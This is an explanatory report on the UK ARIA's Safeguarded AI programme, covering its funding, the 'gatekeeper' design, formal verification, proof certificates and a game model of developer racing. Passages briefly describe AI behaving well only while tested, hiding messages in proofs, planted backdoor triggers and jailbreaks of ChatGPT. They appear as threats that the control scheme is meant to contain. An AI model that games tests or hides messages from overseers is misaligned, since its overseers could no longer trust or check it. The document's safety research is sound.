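# The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and public funding for theoretical AI safety research

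## What is ARIA, and what is the Safeguarded AI programme?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds science with a high risk of failure. The programme began in 2024 with the aim of using mathematical proof, rather than more testing, to give AI systems the kind of numerical safety guarantee that engineers expect of aircraft and nuclear plants. Since late 2025 ARIA has steered the programme towards software tools for proof and towards cybersecurity. ARIA claimed in its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), that very little research money had ever gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety. The programme therefore tests whether a government will pay for theoretical work on AI safety, and for how long.

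### The agency

Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. The Act received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, according to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022), and the agency was legally established on 25 January 2023. Section 3 permits ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Under section 8, ministers cannot dissolve the agency until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. This does not protect ARIA's income, which comes as grants from the Secretary of State, who may attach conditions to them.

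ARIA is modelled on ARPA, the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which is now called DARPA. The British press took to calling ARIA "the British DARPA". The *Explanatory Notes* list what the government wanted to copy: long programmes of work under a single manager, wide freedom for that manager over spending, and a tolerance of failure. They state that "only a small fraction of ambitious goals will be achieved".

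The government first promised ARIA £800 million, in a research roadmap of July 2020. The 2025 Spending Review raised that to at least £1 billion for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (Campaign for Science and Engineering, *R&D in the 2025 Spending Review*). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which sponsored ARIA, then allotted it £220 million for 2026/27, £300 million for each of the next two years and £400 million for 2029/30, or £1.22 billion in all (DSIT, 2025, *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*). UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research, gets £38.6 billion over the same period, so ARIA remains a small part of British science spending.

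ARIA was also slow to start spending. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) puts spending at £30.7 million in 2024–25 and £152.3 million in 2025–26, against a limit of £183.9 million. By March 2026 the agency had 86 staff and 15 programmes.

### How a director builds a programme

Almost every scientific decision at ARIA goes through a programme director, a scientist or engineer who typically serves three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*. Ilan Gur, the founding chief executive, said in PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* that the first question for applicants to the role was what they would do if they could direct £50 million to a research programme to change the future of the UK.

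A new director starts by defining an "opportunity space", which ARIA's *How we work* describes as a field that matters a great deal to society, is underexplored relative to its promise, and is one where new people or money could make a difference. The director then collects comments from researchers and, according to ARIA, publishes a thesis that sets out the programme's objectives and approach. Calls for proposals follow, usually one for each part of the plan. According to ARIA's *How we're working*, the director also leads the review of proposals and the choice of teams. The winners, whom ARIA calls "Creators", can be anyone from a doctoral student to a large company. Once they have funding, the director sets technical goals and can move funds or stop a project that is not working.

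At a conventional research council, academics mostly propose their own projects, and panels of other academics rank them. ARIA starts with a goal, and the director looks for people who can reach it. One convinced director can therefore bring tens of millions of pounds to an unfashionable line of theory, but that funding can disappear just as fast if the director loses confidence in the work or a successor disagrees.

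### The programme and its people

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad" and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist since before its launch, had succeeded him by May 2026, and he stayed on as technical adviser. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who specialises in formal methods and cybersecurity, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She had worked at DARPA twice before.

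Dalrymple's plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let another AI system act only within agreed limits, such as when balancing an electricity grid. TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the launch on 11 April 2024. At the time, ARIA put the funding at £59 million over four years. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives the programme's dates as mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

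The original plan had several strands. In the theory strand, mathematicians and computer scientists would devise formal languages for describing complicated systems and the requirements on them. The tooling strand would turn those languages into software, with interfaces for people to write and inspect the descriptions. A smaller group of social scientists and lawyers would study who gets to decide what counts as acceptable risk. For the machine-learning strand, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop AI systems that could use the tools. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning, joined as scientific director. He discussed the plans for that grant with Dalrymple and Ammann in a conversation that ARIA publicised in its review of 2024. The applications strand was meant to show that the approach worked in at least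 one safety-critical industry.

ARIA has kept only part of this plan. In late 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million into tooling, on the grounds that AI was advancing faster than Dalrymple had expected. It later turned the applications strand towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aims to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical software and the physical systems that depend on it. ARIA has also moved the programme from the "Mathematics for Safe AI" opportunity space, where Ammann's thesis places it, to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", where the current page lists it.

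### Testing and proving

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, with a machine checking each step of the proof. For example, testing a program that sorts lists of numbers shows only that it works on the lists tested, while a proof can show that it works on every list.

If a tester runs the program on 1,000 lists and all of them come out in order, the tester knows that the program handles those 1,000 lists. But ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so even for lists of that length, 1,000 tests cover less than 0.03% of the cases. Mistakes also tend to occur in cases nobody thought to try. Suppose the program drops repeated numbers, so that 5, 2, 5 comes out as 2, 5. A tester who draws numbers at random from a range of a billion will hardly ever produce a list with a repeat, so the faulty program will pass.

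A proof that a program sorts correctly starts with the requirement, which has two parts. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the numbers that went in, each as many times as before. Without the second part, a program that always returned an empty list would qualify. The proof then follows the program's steps. One such program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The result starts as an empty list, which is in order. If the result is in order so far, inserting the next number after every number that is no larger, and before all the rest, keeps it in order and loses nothing. The result is therefore correct after one number, after two, and so on for every list, including those no tester will ever try. In formal verification, a person or an AI system writes this argument in a language strict enough for a small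 program, called a proof checker, to confirm each step.

Errors can still occur if the requirement is wrong, the checker has a fault, or the computer does not behave as the proof assumes. Ammann expects the requirement to become the weak point as proofs get easier to produce, because trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

Engineers have done this for real software. During an earlier period at DARPA, Fisher created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Dalrymple cites as a precedent for his own programme. Ammann describes how its verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by hired hackers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple told TNW that proof can rule out vulnerabilities, but only under assumptions about what an attacker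 can physically do to the machine. Ammann also notes that the labour of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system. Safeguarded AI now rests on a bet that AI can do most of that labour.

An AI system that runs a power grid is much harder to verify than a sorting program. Demand and weather vary by chance, so a sensible requirement will often be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee that harm never occurs. The proof also needs a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the grid and its surroundings behave. If that description is inaccurate, the proof may not hold for the real grid.

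### Theoretical and empirical research

AI safety research divides in a similar way, though less cleanly. Theoretical research mainly produces definitions, theorems or formal languages, while empirical research produces experiments or measurements on existing AI systems. An empirical team might send a chatbot several thousand dangerous requests, count how often it complies, change its training and count again. A theoretical team might define what it means for a controller to stay within a risk limit, then look for the conditions under which two such controllers remain within a limit when connected.

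Dalrymple complained to TNW that the large AI companies' methods "rely on finite samples" and guarantee nothing about behaviour after release. This is true of testing, as the sorting program shows. But an experiment tests the actual system, whereas a theorem applies to a mathematical model that may fit the system poorly. Dalrymple did not want pure theory. He warned that too much emphasis on formal logic would mean building AI capabilities from scratch, and he presented the gatekeeper as a way to combine theory and experiment.

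Only part of the programme's £59 million is for theory. The budget also covers engineering, such as a database that stores proofs and a verified component for a phone. The first call for the theory strand offered £3.5 million, about 6% of the programme's budget.

The comparison covers three kinds of funder. ARIA is a state research agency that spends public money on speculative long-term research and has no duty to regulate or test anything. Government AI safety institutes have a more immediate job. The British one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests advanced AI models and also funds outside research. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Government grants in this area include a Challenge Fund, which the UK Government announced for research on four AI safety and security problems. Philanthropic foundations spend private money, and their donors and trustees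 can enter or leave a field without a minister's approval.

### Timeline

- July 2020: The UK government announces plans to put £800 million into a new agency on the ARPA model.
- 24 February 2022: The Act that creates ARIA receives Royal Assent.
- 25 January 2023: ARIA comes into legal existence.
- Early 2024: ARIA publishes Dalrymple's original programme thesis.
- 11 April 2024: ARIA launches Safeguarded AI with £59 million and opens the first theory call.
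- Mid-2024: Work on the programme begins.
- April 2025: Nine teams join the applications strand, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports.
- June 2025: The Spending Review promises ARIA at least £1 billion over four years.
- July 2025: ARIA signs a collaboration agreement with AISI.
- 30 October 2025: DSIT sets ARIA's allocation for 2026/27 to 2029/30 at £1.22 billion.
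- 28 November 2025: ARIA publishes its explanation of the programme's change of course.
- February 2026: Fisher succeeds Gur as chief executive of ARIA.
- Early 2026: ARIA drops its planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity.
- May 2026: Ammann, by now programme director, publishes the revised thesis.
- 20 May 2026: ARIA issues its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026).
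- Autumn 2026: ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites further proposals on a rolling basis.

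## How was a "gatekeeper" meant to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Dalrymple's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI: Constructing Guaranteed Safety* (2024), proposed that AI systems do most of the work of proving other AI systems safe. People would decide which harms to rule out and how much risk to accept. AI systems would then look for a controller that met those terms and for a proof that it did. A proof checker would have to accept the proof before anyone switched the controller on.

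### The case against testing

Dalrymple started with two common ways of deciding whether to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day). In an evaluation, testers ask the model a fixed set of questions, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if that rate is below some limit. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing unsafe.

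As with the sorting program, passing such tests does little to show that a model is safe. Dalrymple pointed out that users will phrase their requests in ways that no tester tried. They can also build software that feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions, and the number of possible setups grows even faster than the number of possible questions. Red-teamers can invent tests that aren't on a fixed list, but their time is expensive and they cannot try everything.

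The lower the risk limit, the more testing it takes to show that a system meets it. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure, and the result holds only for uses like the ones tested.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Bengio and Ammann, makes the same case at greater length. It points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Someone who tampers with a model during training can plant a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without incident probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the trial. They may become more aggressive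 once they are used to such cars. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

Their favourite precedent is civil engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of theory. They recommend keeping testing as part of a portfolio that ranges from quick evaluations to laborious proofs, because nobody knows when the more dangerous systems will arrive.

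What Dalrymple wanted for a finished system was a statement of this form:

*For every starting condition C in the family I, the probability of an unsafe outcome from C is at most p%.*

The family I contains infinitely many conditions that the system might plausibly encounter. This statement covers every one of them, including the worst, whereas an evaluation gives an average over a sample.

### Three jobs for AI

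The gatekeeper in the 2024 thesis has three AI components, each made by further training a copy of a frontier model.

The world-modelling component helps people write down how the relevant part of the world behaves. It uses scientific papers, measurements and conversations with engineers to propose changes to a shared mathematical model. It also helps groups state which outcomes they would accept. Human reviewers examine every proposed change, much as software companies review code, and a version-control system records the result.

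The proof-search component looks for a proof certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. A valid certificate proves that the specification holds in the world model. The component passes each candidate to a proof checker that people have formally verified.

The training component produces the controller that will do the job. It resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and reward, except that it favours neural networks that are easy to prove things about, which it might achieve by shrinking the network. If the checker finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, the controller can then be trained on that situation.

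Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's preferred examples. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he said that balancing the British grid cost about £3 billion a year, up from roughly half a billion ten years earlier, because renewable supply is harder to match to demand. Under his scheme, grid engineers and AI assistants would model demand, weather, batteries and power lines. Regulators and the public would have a say in the acceptable chance of a blackout. The training component would propose a controller for charging and discharging the batteries, and the proof-search component would try to prove that the controller keeps the chance of a blackout within that limit under every condition in the model. The two components would repeat these steps until the checker accepted a certificate, and the operator would deploy the controller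 only after that.

Dalrymple wanted the AI models that talk to people to stay at roughly human level, but would have allowed far more capable systems to search for proofs and train controllers. A proof is equally good whichever system finds it, provided the checker works. People cannot rely on a persuasive explanation of how the grid behaves in the same way, and Dalrymple worried that a very capable system might be too persuasive for people to talk to safely.

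Dalrymple described to the Future of Life Institute the precautions for using an AI system that might be hostile. It would run on formally verified hardware with a formally verified operating system, to limit what information gets in or out. Its operators would pose a problem with a single best answer and require a proof that the answer is correct and unique. Only the answer would get out, because a hostile system could hide a message in how it chose to write the proof. A controller with millions of parameters will rarely be a unique solution, so Dalrymple also allowed for a weaker requirement, a measured limit on how much influence the system could exert through its answer.

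Dalrymple meant each strand of the programme to answer an objection he expected. The theory and tooling strands would counter the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning strand would show, at least in simulation, that provably safe controllers could outperform ordinary ones, and the applications strand would put one into actual use. Dalrymple conceded that the machine-learning work could also help people misuse AI, since a method for making AI meet any specification also works for bad ones. He therefore wanted that strand to operate in secret, with a board deciding what to publish, while the theory and its software stayed open.

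### What counts as guaranteed safe

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the wider family of such approaches its name, guaranteed safe AI. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It must meet three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
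- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that an estimate converges on the truth.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where that is feasible.

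The formal version of the definition allows for some ignorance about the world. It treats a world model as a function

*m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))*

which takes the current state of the world (from S) and the system's action (from A) and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next (O) and the state that follows. A model that returned a single distribution would commit its builders to exact odds. With a set, they can admit that they do not know the odds, a situation that economists call Knightian uncertainty, and the guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set. The paper recommends this for human behaviour in particular, which nobody can predict both accurately and transparently.

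The 2024 thesis includes a sample specification. In words, it requires that

*P(the controller's actions lead to harm to someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000.*

The world model has to run twice for each possible outcome of chance events, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. Only harm that appears in the first run but not the second counts against the AI. A controller that never acts therefore satisfies the specification perfectly, so the designers need a separate requirement that the controller does its job. Failing to prevent harm also never counts, so a hospital monitor would not violate the specification by staying silent while a patient dies who would have died without the monitor.

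Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that handles the silent monitor differently. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The monitor's silence was therefore harmful if the default is that patients survive and an alarm would have saved this patient. Someone has to choose the default for every situation, and they admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

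The paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, so level 5 means something different on each one.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
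| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited and tractable properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
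| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all with human audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | As level 6, with the search aimed at likely failures |
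| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proof about the sorting program comes close to level 5 for world models, because it holds for every list, whatever happens outside the computer. A proof about a power grid would depend on what happens outside the computer. Level 7 for specifications looks more like an ideal than a target, since people do not agree on what they want.

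According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The programme soon lowered this standard. In a later version of its thesis, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning strand to methods at levels 7 to 9 because he was unsure that AI could find full proofs for systems of this kind. At level 7, the estimate of risk would become correct given unlimited computing time, but after any finite time it may be wrong by an unknown amount. Dalrymple also required a search for worst cases, which helps but does not turn the estimate into a bound.

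Dalrymple and colleagues also list eight applications, some much closer to a formal specification than others. For translating a program between programming languages, the main requirement is precise: both versions must behave identically. The requirements for a household robot include that no harm comes to humans, and those for a medical adviser include that it diagnoses diseases precisely. Somebody would still have to turn these requirements into mathematics. Two of the applications, translating code and replacing faulty software with verified versions, resemble the work the programme later turned to.

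### A certificate, step by step

A small example shows what a certificate is and why an untrusted AI system can supply one. Suppose the load on a piece of equipment has levels from 0 to 10. At each step, it rises by one level with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. The process stops safely if the load reaches 0, and the equipment fails if it reaches 10. The load is now 3, and the specification allows a failure probability of at most 1%.

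The rule for the load's movement is the world model. The certificate is a function that gives each level a danger score:

*V(x) = 2^(x−10)*

The score doubles with every level. It is 1/1,024 at level 0, 1/128 at level 3, 1/2 at level 9 and 1 at level 10. A checker has to confirm that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 at the point of failure, and that from each level between 1 and 9 the expected score after the next step is no higher than the present score. A rise doubles the score and a fall halves it, so the expected score is

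*(1/3) × 2V(x) + (2/3) × V(x)/2 = (2/3)V(x) + (1/3)V(x) = V(x).*

The expected score therefore never rises. Since it starts at 1/128, it is at most 1/128 after any number of steps. If *f* is the probability that the equipment has failed by then, the expected score is at least *f*, because the score is 1 when the equipment has failed and at least 0 otherwise. So *f* is at most 1/128, or about 0.78%. This holds for any number of steps, so the bound covers the whole future and the specification holds.

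In this case it is possible to work out the exact probability as well. Every run eventually stops, either at 10 with a score of 1 or at 0 with a score of 1/1,024. The expected score stays at exactly 1/128 throughout, which gives

*f + (1 − f)/1,024 = 1/128*

and so *f* = 7/1,023, or 0.68%. The certificate overstates the risk slightly because it treats a safe ending as if it had a score of zero. For comparison, a tester who simulated 100 runs would have about an even chance of seeing no failure at all.

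Checking V took one short calculation, or nine if the checker takes the levels one at a time. Finding it is harder, because nothing in the description of the load points directly to powers of two. A searcher might first try *x*/10, which passes every check because the expected score falls by 1/30 at each step. But the bound it gives, 30%, is too loose to be useful. The searcher might then try 3^(x−10), which would give a bound of 1/2,187, or 0.05%. That bound must be wrong because it is lower than the real risk, and the checker will find that the expected score rises by two-ninths at every step. The searcher needs a function that is steep enough to give a useful bound but shallow enough to be valid.

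A confused or dishonest AI system can waste the checker's time with bad functions, but it cannot get a false bound accepted unless the checker itself is faulty. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is the easy part, and note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would need to understand that code and the specification, but not the proof or the AI system that found it.

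The certificate also covers more than the single model it began with. If the probability of a rise is *p*, the expected score after one step is V(x) × (1 + 3*p*)/2, which does not exceed V(x) as long as *p* is at most 1/3. The bound of 0.78% therefore holds even if *p* is unknown or changes from step to step, provided it never exceeds 1/3. This is why it is useful for a world model to return a set of distributions. The certificate offers no protection if that set is too small. For example, if *p* were really 0.4, the chance of failure would be about 4.2%.

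A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. In the thesis, Dalrymple listed supermartingale certificates alongside barrier certificates and several types from computer science. Barrier certificates use a related function to separate a system from its unsafe states. He wanted a single language in which an AI system could combine all these certificates, and much of the mathematics that ARIA later funded served that aim.

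Realistic systems are far larger than the example. A hundred such loads have more than 10^104 joint states, so no checker can examine them one by one. Electrical quantities also vary continuously, and a neural network with complicated behaviour determines the odds at each step. Dalrymple proposed dividing the space of states into a finite number of regions and having the certificate bound the risk across each region at once. Whether the method is practical depends on how many regions that takes and whether an AI system can find suitable functions for them. He told the Future of Life Institute that the scheme was still mostly theoretical, and hoped for a demonstration in a few fields around 2028.

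### Checks while the system runs

For a system as large as a grid, Dalrymple proposed checking a high-performing controller's choices as it made them, because he did not expect anyone to prove in advance that it would always choose well. The deployed system would contain that controller, a much simpler backup controller whose only task is safety, and a checker between them. In the interview he used "gatekeeper" to mean only the checker, whereas the 2024 thesis uses it for the whole workflow.

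Before each action, the checker tests whether the backup would still very probably be able to bring the system back to safety afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, or if the checker runs out of time, the backup takes over at once, which it can do because the previous check established that the system was still recoverable. For example, a grid controller could drain a battery to meet a surge in demand only if the backup could keep the power on from the resulting state.

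The proof before deployment is then about this procedure, not the controller's judgement. It has the same structure as the proof about the sorting program. It shows that the system starts in a recoverable state and that, if the system is recoverable at one step, it is very probably recoverable at the next.

The word "probably" matters when a system runs for a long time, because small risks add up. If each step carried a separate one-in-a-million risk of failure and the controller acted once a minute, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 41%. Keeping the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 would require a risk per step below about 2 in 10 billion. The later text of the thesis requires guarantees only over a finite period, which are easier to prove but cover less time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited time, then verify it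 again or shut it down.

The backup controller is itself hard to design. A car at speed or a power grid under load cannot just stop, as a chatbot can, so the backup must be simple enough to verify and good enough to handle any state in which the checker relies on it. The safer the operators want to be, the more often the checker will hand control to the backup, and the less they gain from the better controller.

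### Why rivals might agree

A company that stops to prove its AI safe may lose to a competitor that does not. In the thesis, Dalrymple proposed an answer that the programme later gave up. He argued that if researchers could show that provably safe systems were feasible, it might become rational for competing developers to restrict themselves to such systems for a time. They would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, partly to build defences against any dangerous AI that appeared later. Once those defences were good enough, they would release the full potential of superhuman AI. He suggested that this could work if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

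The appendix to the thesis backs this up with a game between two developers. Each chooses either to build safely or to race ahead with mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. Dalrymple's main assumptions were:

- Mainstream AI causes a catastrophic accident with probability 50%, and safe AI with probability 0.6%.
- A safe developer beats a racing one 5% of the time. Two developers who make the same choice each have an even chance.
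- The loser keeps 10% of the value if the winner used mainstream AI, but at least 99% if the winner built safely, because a safe project would share its benefits.
- Money a year from now is worth 5.33% less in the sense that interest rates imply, so each year's delay multiplies value by γ = 1/1.0533.

The cost of waiting depends on the length of the restricted period, T years, and on the fraction of mainstream AI's value available during it, written α₀. Over the whole future, building safely then keeps a fraction

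*α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T*

of what mainstream AI would be worth. For a successful programme, Dalrymple took T as 10 years and α₀ as 16.9%. Since γ^10 is about 0.59, α comes to about 0.66, so even a long period with modest returns leaves most of the total value intact.

These are the resulting payoffs to one developer:

| | Rival builds safely | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer builds safely** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
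| **Developer races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes mostly from multiplying a 95% chance of winning by a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, which makes 0.475. The remaining 0.03 comes from the cases in which the safe rival wins and shares. If the rival builds safely, a developer does better by also building safely, because 0.66 is more than 0.51. But if the rival races, the developer does better by racing too, because 0.28 is more than 0.08. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both build safely and one in which both race, and in each of them neither developer would want to change course alone. Games of this type are called stag hunts, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

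If the wait is too long or the restricted systems earn too little, the safe equilibrium disappears. With Dalrymple's other numbers, it exists only when α is at least about 0.505. At α₀ = 5%, the wait can be at most just over 14 years. A 15-year wait requires an α₀ of nearly 9%. His round figures of 15 years and 5% therefore do not quite meet this condition, although the error is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

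Dalrymple thought that most people were much more pessimistic about the inputs. In the later text's description of his chart, the current perception is 30 years and 3%. Under the model, mutual caution would then be worth about 0.23 to each side, less than the 0.28 from mutual racing, so neither side would gain from agreeing to it. He hoped that a successful programme would move the perception to 13 years and 6%. Mutual caution would then narrowly be an equilibrium, because building safely alongside a safe rival yields 0.53, compared with 0.50 for racing against one.

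Even then, the model shows only that cooperation is possible, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium. A developer's choice depends on how likely its rival is to build safely. With the payoffs in the table, a developer should build safely if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will. At 13 years and 6%, it needs to be about 87% confident, because the gain from both building safely is much smaller than the loss from doing so alone.

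Proof certificates might supply some of that confidence. One developer could check another's certificate without having to trust them, and cryptographic methods might allow this without revealing the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which governments could ratify because each side could verify what the others were doing. The comparison is incomplete, because a valid certificate shows that one particular system is safe, not that its owner has no other system in training. To rule that out, developers would need some control over computing hardware, and the paper mentions chips with provable limits on where and for how long they run.

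The most contestable number in the model is the 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple used a mathematical argument about distances between probability distributions to defend it as the least confident estimate for an event with two outcomes. Companies that build frontier models are unlikely to choose their strategy on that basis. If both developers put the risk at 10%, racing against a safe rival would be worth about 0.89, far more than the 0.66 from restraint. If Dalrymple's figures of 10 years and 16.9% are kept, restraint is the better choice only if the developers believe that mainstream AI has at least a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe.

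Dalrymple also considered a discount rate of 1%, which economists sometimes propose for the distant future. At that rate, the necessary level of fear drops to about 9%. He told the Future of Life Institute that the safe equilibrium could last for about 12 years at ordinary economic discount rates, and much longer if people came to accept a lower social rate, as has begun to happen with climate change. A government might accept a lower rate, but a company that has to raise money from investors every year would find it harder to do so.

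The assumption about sharing matters nearly as much. At 10 years and 16.9%, racing would again be the better choice unless the winner of a race between two safe developers left the loser with about half as much as it kept. Dalrymple made it part of the definition of a safe design that the winner would share almost equally. No certificate can establish that the winner will do so, so the rivals would have to agree on sharing before either had won.

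## What mathematics has the programme paid for?

Most of the mathematics that ARIA has funded addresses the problem of describing a system with very different parts in a single formal language, so that one proof can cover all of it. A power grid involves switches that are either open or closed, batteries that charge continuously, weather that varies randomly and, under Dalrymple's plan, a neural network that controls the batteries. Engineers have good notations for each of these, but if a computer cannot compare the notations, it cannot detect conflicts between the models written in them. For example, a proof that a battery is safe might assume a temperature below 40°C while the weather model allows 45°C.

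### One language for many kinds of model

ARIA asked the theory teams to jointly write a single, dissertation-length definition of a language's syntax and semantics. The syntax would set rules for building large models out of smaller ones and for storing them so that people could track changes. The semantics would give every expression an exact mathematical meaning. According to ARIA's programme page, the language had to cover world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates.

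Ammann explains that differential equations, Petri nets and Markov processes (random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one) each suit only some systems, so adopting one as the programme's notation would limit what the programme could verify. She wants a common layer in which people can express all of these and combine them. It should allow infinitely many states, continuous or random change, and uncertainty with or without known odds. She requires only that the space of states be σ-compact, which roughly means that a sequence of manageable pieces covers it. The number line is σ-compact because the stretches from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on eventually reach every number.

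Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematical account of data tables that later became the basis for the database language SQL. The comparison sets a high standard, because a language that can express almost anything is usually hard to compute with, and ARIA's call for theory proposals asked for representations that computers could use in practice.

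The programme has funded work in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect rather than what they consist of. A category has objects and arrows between them, and when one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into one. Libkind and Myers (2025) apply this to systems in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. They remark that "system" has no fully agreed definition and doesn't need one, because circuits, differential equations and random processes all consist of joined parts. If the rules for joining parts are the same in each case, a theorem about joining them can be proved once for all cases.

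ARIA funded 22 theory projects. Their titles suggest five groups, although several projects would fit into more than one.

| Subject | Project leaders | Closed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining systems and their specifications | Myers; Capucci; Gambino; Corfield; Master and Mihejevs | Master and Mihejevs |
| Forms of world model | Kammar; Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Rosas | Kammar |
| Probability and other uncertainty | Kosoy; Staton; Zanasi; Sobocinski; Bonchi | Kosoy; Zanasi |
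| Random programs and distributed systems | Yoshida; Silva; Rajani and Orchard | Yoshida; Silva |
| Certificates and automated verification | Giacobbe; Abate; Calinescu; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Gogioso | Gogioso |

ARIA does not explain whether a closed project finished its work or stopped early.

### When safe parts make a safe whole

Verifying a system one part at a time takes far less work than verifying it as a whole. A hundred of the loads in the earlier example have far too many joint states to check, but checking each load separately involves only 1,100 states. However, parts affect one another. For example, a battery may be safe only if its charger never sends more than 50 amps.

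In the 1980s the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026) turn this method into algebra in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. ARIA supported each of them under a separate grant.

They start with a Moore machine, which has a set of states and two rules. The update rule *u* takes the present state *s* and an input *i* to the next state. The view rule *v* takes the present state to an output. Let φ pick out the safe states, α the inputs that meet the assumption and γ the outputs that meet the guarantee. To certify the machine, a checker must confirm that

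*φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)),*

*φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).*

A safe state and a permitted input must lead to another safe state, and a safe state must produce a permitted output. These two conditions have the same shape as the machine's two rules. Capucci and Myers therefore treat a certified machine as a Moore machine in a setting where every set has its acceptable members labelled. The wiring between machines has this shape too, since it carries outputs out of the parts and inputs into them. Mathematicians call this two-way arrangement a lens, and the usual way of composing lenses works for machines, wiring and certificates.

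Under the resulting rule, once a checker has certified each part, it only has to check how the parts connect. Together, the parts' guarantees and the assumption about outside inputs must imply every part's assumption and the guarantee of the whole. If the charger guarantees at most 45 amps and the battery assumes at most 50, the battery's assumption holds, and nobody needs to look inside the charger again.

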